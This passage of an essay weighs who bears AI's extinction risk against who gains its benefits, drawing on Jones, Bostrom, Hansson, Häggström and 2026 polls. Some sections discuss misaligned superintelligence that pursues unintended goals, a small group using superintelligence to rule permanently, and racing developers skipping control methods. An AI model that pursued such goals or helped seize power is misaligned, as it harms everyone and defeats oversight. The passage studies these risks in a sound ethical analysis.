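The error comes from the denominator in Jones's formula for the dollar value of a year of life, *u*(*c*)/*u*′(*c*). Rich people barely notice another dollar, so *u*′(*c*) is small and the dollar value is high, even if they enjoy their lives no more than anyone else.

But anyone who rejects dollar values for deaths should also be wary of them for benefits. Estimates of who gains from AI mostly use money, and a dollar is worth more to a poor person. If A has half the world's income and a fifth of its people, its income per person is four times that elsewhere. With logarithmic utility, a dollar elsewhere is worth four times as much. A's 60 units of benefit would compare with 160 elsewhere instead of 40, which cuts its share to 27%. If every life counts equally, the ratio of benefit share to loss share would be about 1.4 for A and 0.9 elsewhere.

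If the benefits are in dollars, the original 3 and 0.5 therefore mix two standards, and using either one throughout leaves a much smaller gap. This correction is probably too large, because most of the benefit outside the United States currently goes to other rich countries, where a dollar isn't worth four times as much. It is still one of the better arguments that the mismatch is overstated, and it doesn't require valuing lives by income.

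All three measures in the table also assume that extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier doubts that governments act as if this were true. By her rough estimate, US spending on asteroid defense implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. People may care less about extinction than about ordinary deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to think about.

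### Future generations and cultures

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, consider this the greatest loss by far. The forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against this view and objects to judging AI by different standards from those we use for housing, medicine or war.

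If future people count, how the loss is divided also depends on where they would live. The United Nations projects that more than a third of the world's people will live in Africa by 2100, compared with under a fifth today, so a larger share of the loss would fall outside the states that now build AI. Beyond a century or two, comparing losses by country means little because nobody knows which countries will exist.

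But caring about the future can also favor taking more risk. Jones considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, with γ at 2. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7% to 3%, because there is more to lose. If the AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from counting a bigger population, which people can discount if they don't think a bigger population is better in itself.

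A count of deaths also leaves out the loss of cultures. The world has about 7,000 languages, more than 800 of them in Papua New Guinea. Extinction would end every language, religion, cuisine and body of law. Counting each language equally puts nearly all of this loss outside the United States and China, whereas counting each country equally makes the loss the same everywhere, since Tonga and the United States would both lose everything.

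It is hard to say who would bear these losses, since nobody would be left to miss a language. But people alive now want to pass things on. If a grandmother is teaching her grandchildren Welsh, extinction would ruin that project, even if she expected to die first. Measuring her loss only by her remaining years of life and her income would leave this out.

### If some people survive

The argument that everyone loses equally assumes that everyone dies, but a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave survivors. Bostrom himself thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would kill everybody.

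His simplest model gives the same life expectancy for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for the certain death of 97% of people. But the two have very different implications for the mismatch claim. In the second case, if the surviving 3% of humanity all lived in state A, a person there would have a 15% chance of surviving, and people elsewhere would have none. Jones similarly notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people feel that extinction is worse.

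Some outcomes that kill few people could be even more unequal. If a small group used superintelligence to rule permanently, it would take nearly all the benefits, and everyone else, including most people in A, would bear the harm. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that fates worse than death already exist and that more powerful technology could make them worse.

The larger extinction's share of AI's total expected harm, the more equally that harm is spread. Suppose extinction makes up a share *e* of the total, and A bears a share *h* of the rest. Counting lives equally, A bears 20% of the harm from extinction, so its share of the total is 0.2*e* + *h*(1 − *e*). If A is well protected from other disasters and *h* is 10%, its share is 19% when extinction makes up nine tenths of the expected harm and 11% when it makes up one tenth. If A is the main target of other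 disasters and *h* is 40%, its share is 22% in the first case and 38% in the second. A high risk of extinction therefore weakens both the argument that poorer countries bear more than their share of the danger and the argument that AI-developing states do.

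## Whether an equally shared risk is a fair one

Equal extinction risk also bears on premise 3 of the mismatch claim, the judgment that the whole arrangement is unjust. Someone could use it to argue that the danger from AI, unlike the benefits, falls on people fairly:

1. Other things being equal, a distribution is less unjust the more equal it is.
2. Everyone has the same chance of dying if AI causes human extinction.
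3. AI's benefits are very unequal.
4. So the distribution of extinction risk is less unjust than the distribution of benefits.

Anyone who accepts step 1 should probably accept the conclusion. But the conclusion compares the distribution of benefits with the distribution of risks, while the mismatch claim is about whether each group's benefit is in proportion to its risk. Equal risk combined with unequal benefit is therefore a mismatch. In the two-group example at the start, everyone faced the same danger, but the ratio of benefit to risk was 3 for one group and 0.5 for the other.

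Making a risk more equal can create a mismatch between risk and benefit. Suppose Ana and Ben run a fishing boat. Ana takes 90% of the profit and does 90% of the dangerous work, and Ben has 10% of each, so the ratio of profit share to risk share is 1 for both. If they then split the dangerous work equally but leave the profit as it was, Ana's ratio rises to 1.8 and Ben's falls to 0.2. Ben can now complain that he does half the dangerous work for 10% of the profit.

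### A factory and a gambler

Suppose an automated chemical plant has a 0.1% chance each year of exploding and killing all 10,000 people in a town. It earns $10 million a year for its ten owners, who live in the town, and does nothing for anyone else there. Everyone runs the same risk. If each resident would want $10,000 a year to put up with it, each owner is $990,000 ahead and each of the other 9,990 people is $10,000 behind. Paying every resident that amount would cost ten times the plant's profit, so the town as a whole would be better off without the plant, even though the owners have good reason to keep it running.

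Raising the profit to $200 million would make the total positive, but the same 9,990 people would still be worse off. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to standard risk analysis because it adds up everyone's benefits and subtracts everyone's risks, so a large enough gain to one person can justify endangering another. His example is a polluting factory whose neighbors bear all of the health risk and get only a small part of the economic gain. Unlike the factory, the town's plant also endangers its owners, but that doesn't help the neighbors.

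Step 1 could still be true, since the plant would be worse in one respect if the owners lived safely upwind. But a risk can also become more equal by reaching more people. If a leak threatened only one street, and a taller chimney then spread the same danger to the whole town, the risk would be more equal but the town would be worse off. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes this case, but extinction risk is equal in this way, because it reaches everyone.

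In a second example, both the risk and the benefit are shared equally. A man in a theater with 999 other people can press a button that gives him a 99% chance of winning $10 million and a 1% chance of setting off a bomb that kills everyone in the building, including him. He presses it, wins, and splits the money equally, so each person gets $10,000. Many of the others would still be furious, because he gambled with their lives without asking.

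His risk was the same size as theirs, but he chose it. Hansson writes that it makes a moral difference whether someone risks their own life or another person's to get rich. He criticizes the method of maximizing expected utility, which, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes, treats exposing oneself to a danger for some gain exactly like exposing someone else to it.

### Which complaints equality answers

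People at risk from AI could have several different complaints, and equal risk answers only one of them.

| Complaint | Does equal risk answer it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| They face more danger than others do | Yes | Spreading or reducing the danger |
| They get less benefit for the same danger | No | A fairer split of the benefits |
| Nobody compensated them for the danger | No | Enough benefit to make up for it |
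| Nobody asked them | No | A real chance to refuse |

One of the last three can be present without the others. Suppose the plant earned $1 billion a year and its owners paid every resident the $10,000. The residents would be compensated, but each owner would still make about $90 million a year, and the residents would have had no say. If the town also voted to approve the plant, that would partly establish consent, but the split would be just as lopsided. A person could reasonably think a lopsided split is fine once everyone has agreed to it and nobody loses, but to apply that view to AI, they would still need to show that people agreed.

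### Compensation for a risk nobody survives

Compensation usually comes after the harm, as when a driver's insurer pays the person he injured. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so people would have to be compensated beforehand or in the outcomes where things go well. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that people exposed to the risk should share in the good outcomes. It gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she would bear her share of the risk from creating superintelligence, the paper argues, fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if it turns out well.

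Under the Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, even if the harm never happens, and especially when full compensation afterward would be impossible.

Suppose the girl has 60 years left and the chance of extinction is 5%. Her expected loss is 3 years. She can receive compensation only in the 95% of cases in which she survives, so it has to be worth 3/0.95, or about 3.2 extra good years. If the risk is four times as high, at 20%, the compensation has to be worth 15 years, which is nearly five times as much.

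By this reasoning, step 2 counts against the present arrangement rather than defending it. If benefits should be commensurate with risk, and everyone bears the same risk, then everyone has the same claim on the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues ask for less than this. They want a "reasonable degree" of compensation or sharing, and only from people who already care about fairness. That allows engineers and investors to earn more for their work and money.

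One reply is that people already receive compensation in the form of cheap or free models. Bostrom and colleagues themselves make a related point when they warn that a badly designed scheme could stop useful risk-taking. Suppose a developer creates 100 units of value, keeps 10, and imposes 20 units of expected harm on other people. Those people gain 90 units and lose 20, so they are 70 units ahead. But if the developer had to pay for the harm and got no credit for the 90 units it gave away, it would lose 10 units and wouldn't build the product.

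So it seems right to count users' gains as compensation, but everybody bears the risk, including people who don't use AI. Two billion people have no internet access, according to figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, and the girl in Azerbaijan may be one of them. She might still gain indirectly, for example from a medicine that AI helped to discover.

Paying her directly could become cheap if superintelligence made the world rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues consider a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. This would cost 5% of the world's output if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They think superintelligence could bring that much growth. But the girl would find it hard to enforce a promise made now to share the wealth.

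### Hansson's conditions for imposing a risk

Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. He thinks it must be possible to override that right, or nobody could drive a car. He tries five rules for when one person may expose another to a risk, each new one meant to fix a problem with the previous one.

| A person may face a risk from others if | Problem |
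|---|---|
| 1. The benefit to anyone at all outweighs it | It allows some people to endanger others for profit |
| 2. The benefit to her outweighs it | It bans nearly everything, including strangers' driving |
| 3. As in rule 2, or several people face the same risk within a system that benefits her more than it endangers her | It lets people trade only one kind of risk for the same kind |
| 4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | She may be barely better off while others prosper |
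| 5. As in rule 4, and the system is equitable | It doesn't specify what counts as equitable |

Rule 3 permits driving, because each driver endangers the others and all of them get to drive. It doesn't cover a person who is endangered by a nearby factory whose product she never buys, but who buys the product of a faraway factory that endangers people who don't buy it. Rule 4 permits that kind of exchange. Rule 4 would also permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. Hansson adds the last condition to exclude such a society, because he thinks people at risk also have a right to a fair share of the advantages.

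When everyone faces the same extinction risk, AI satisfies rules 3 and 4 as long as everybody gains on balance, but the equal risk does little to satisfy rule 5. Hansson's two-class society has unequal risks as well as unequal rewards, but his demand for a fair share of the advantages also applies when the risks are equal. In the two-group example with the smallest expected harm, everyone else was better off with AI, yet a person in state A gained about seven times as much as a person elsewhere. Whether that is equitable depends on a standard Hansson leaves open, and he calls the whole rule preliminary. If the expected harm left people elsewhere worse off on balance, AI would fail rule 4.

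Under Hansson's rule, a developer has to give reasons why this particular woman in Malawi should face the risk, whereas standard risk analysis requires only showing that the risk is worth taking overall.

### Unequal benefits from a safe technology

Arguments that people should be compensated for bearing AI's risks get weaker as AI gets safer. If the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, the girl in Azerbaijan would be owed almost nothing for bearing it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case that she has a claim to benefit from AI would be as strong as before, since they mention the imposition of risk only in a list of further arguments that they don't develop.

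They open with obstetric forceps, an invention that posed no danger to people who went without it. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps in the early 1600s that saved mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect its business. If the Chamberlens did wrong, it was by withholding this benefit from women elsewhere, who went on dying in births that forceps could have made safer until a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in the 1700s.

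Each of their five grounds supports the claim by a different argument:

- Human rights: where a technology is the best practical way to meet people's basic needs, those who control it can have a duty to help provide it.
- Beneficence: people who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- Luck: a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country, through no fault of her own.
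- Shared knowledge: AI companies build on centuries of other people's work and owe something in return.
- The world economy: its rules are unjust, and people with the power to make up for that should do so.

Most of these are open to dispute. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public good don't have to pay for it, which would free AI companies from any debt for shared knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the companies do more than receive it, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into products they sell. That is a good reason to think the companies owe something, but it doesn't explain why they should repay a fisherman on a remote island. Here Gabriel and Kasirzadeh fall back on the practical point that nobody could work out who contributed what.

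The argument from luck is the best support for step 1. If it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, then equal risk is better than risk that falls mostly on the unlucky. But whether someone is worse off depends on how her whole life goes. Someone born in Malawi who faces the same danger as an American but gets much less from AI is still worse off through no fault of her own, so by the same principle, the mismatch between risk and benefit is also bad.

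Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone is owed a significant benefit, though not necessarily an equal one, and that some people may be owed more. They reject only the claim that inventors may keep the benefits for themselves. Ordinary sales can be enough if people can afford the price. But an opportunity counts only if people can use it, so a free chatbot would do nothing to meet the claim of someone without electricity. By this standard, the spread of cheap AI has already met part of the obligation, and the remaining injustice is mostly toward people who get almost nothing.

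### Asking eight billion people

Sharing a risk equally does not give people a say in whether to take it. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) describes a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, even though the driver would die with them. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether he could put them at risk by releasing a new model.

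Häggström doesn't conclude that Altman needs everyone's permission. Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse, but if everyone could veto any project that affected them, most technological progress would stop, including the kind that made people richer. In Hansson's everyday version of this problem, you could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and we would all block each other.

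Häggström instead wants democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He wrote in 2025 that the world had none of this. Such consent would still be weaker than a patient's, because the people who lost the vote would face the risk anyway. It also matters who votes. If 60% of Americans approved a risk to all of humanity, they would be less than 3% of the people facing it. The worldwide majority that Häggström asked for in his reply to Bostrom would avoid this problem.

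Voters would also need to know how many times the risk would be taken. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for what AI could do, and proposed calling this number a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the first would use up a total limit of 2%, and the chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half.

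People differ in how much risk they will accept, but extinction risk is the same for everyone, so they can't each choose their own level. A cautious person can avoid motorcycles, but not the risk that the boldest AI developer is willing to take. In this respect an equal risk is worse than an unequal one, because nobody can opt out of it.

Consent could also make the outcome fairer. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, expect that involving more groups in decisions about AI would add perspectives and so probably spread both the risks and the benefits more equally. They also argue that it makes little sense to hold people responsible for something they can't influence. If that is right, ordinary people in most countries have little responsibility for how AI turns out, although they would die with everyone else if it went wrong.

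### Whether shared danger makes developers careful

People who share a risk they create have more reason to reduce it than people who impose it on others from safety. An AI executive whose own children would die in an extinction has a strong reason to prevent one, while a factory owner who lives far from the factory's pollution has no such reason to prevent it. Sharing the risk doesn't answer the complaint about consent, but it could make the danger smaller, which matters more to most people than who gave permission.

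If the executive considers only her own interests, how careful she should be depends on what she stands to gain. Suppose she and an ordinary person both have 40 years left, and a successful launch would be worth ten extra good years to her and one to him. She breaks even when the risk *x* satisfies 10(1 − *x*) = 40*x*, which gives 20%. He breaks even at about 2.4%. Both would lose the same 40 years, but she should accept roughly eight times the risk. Her exposure to the danger therefore protects him less than it would if they stood to gain equally.

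Competition further weakens the executive's incentive to hold back. Suppose any launch carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a rival is 90% likely to launch if she doesn't. Holding back then cuts the risk only from 10% to 9%, which is worth 0.4 years of life to her. Without a rival, she would launch only if success were worth more than about 4.4 years to her. With a rival, that threshold falls to about 0.44 years. If she believes her own model would carry a risk of only 8%, launching first seems safer to her than holding back and facing a 9% risk.

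Häggström thinks reasoning of this kind partly explains why companies race. Their leaders say that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't, or that they had better be the ones to build it. DeepMind's founders set out to build it for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Ignorance of the danger can't explain the race, since Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023 and went on building. Bostrom and colleagues say that developers in a race spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make their models slower or more expensive.

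The Manhattan Project is an older case. Some of its physicists wondered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, including their own. They investigated and judged it very unlikely, although their report also called for more work on the question. Sharing the danger apparently led them to check, but the project was racing to finish during a war and went ahead with the test in July 1945 without waiting for certainty.

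Events in 2026 fit the same pattern. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that leaders of American AI companies jointly called for slower frontier development in September. President Trump opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and someone who doesn't believe in a danger has no reason to be careful about it.

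Shared danger might still help rivals reach an agreement. Häggström writes that China's leaders are unlikely to be any keener than America's to destroy the world. In the example, each executive would save 4 years if both sides stopped but only 0.4 by stopping alone, so the danger is a much better reason to sign a deal than to slow down without one.

### Whether Americans and Chinese agreed to the risk

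Most Americans would like AI to slow down too. In February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times put those shares at 64% and 8%, and found that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

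Because poll answers depend on how pollsters ask the question, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. Many people choose a middle option when pollsters offer one, as 37% did in one Pew survey. In that survey, 52% were still more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

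People can think AI is moving too fast without refusing the risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and that most think their country must develop it faster than China does. This seems to conflict with Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The results probably differ because CBS News let respondents favor both caution and a lead over China, while Fox News made voters choose between them.

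Americans are also less worried about extinction than about hacking or jobs. The Pulse of NH describes an October 2026 poll in which 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk that it would break into secure computer systems. In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. Some of that half may think they're getting a fair deal. Still, a third of adults is a lot of people to expose to what they consider a high risk of extinction.

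More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to figures quoted in Qian's *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*. Qian argues that this reflects more than enthusiasm. More than 24 million workers in state industry had lost their jobs by the end of 1999 as the government restructured it, and people learned to treat adapting as the only permissible response to upheaval. If Qian is right, high approval is weak evidence that people would accept the risk if they felt free to refuse it. The question also asked about benefits and harms in general, not about a chance of extinction.

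It is therefore hard to say that the people of either country agreed to the risk. The divide that matters for consent is between the few thousand executives, investors and officials who decide how fast to build AI and everyone else, including most Americans and Chinese people. Political spending widens this divide. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation.

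Americans do have more say than people abroad. They can vote for members of Congress who would regulate AI companies, and data centers were a prominent issue in several 2026 campaigns. The girl's parents in Azerbaijan can't vote in any election that could slow those companies down.
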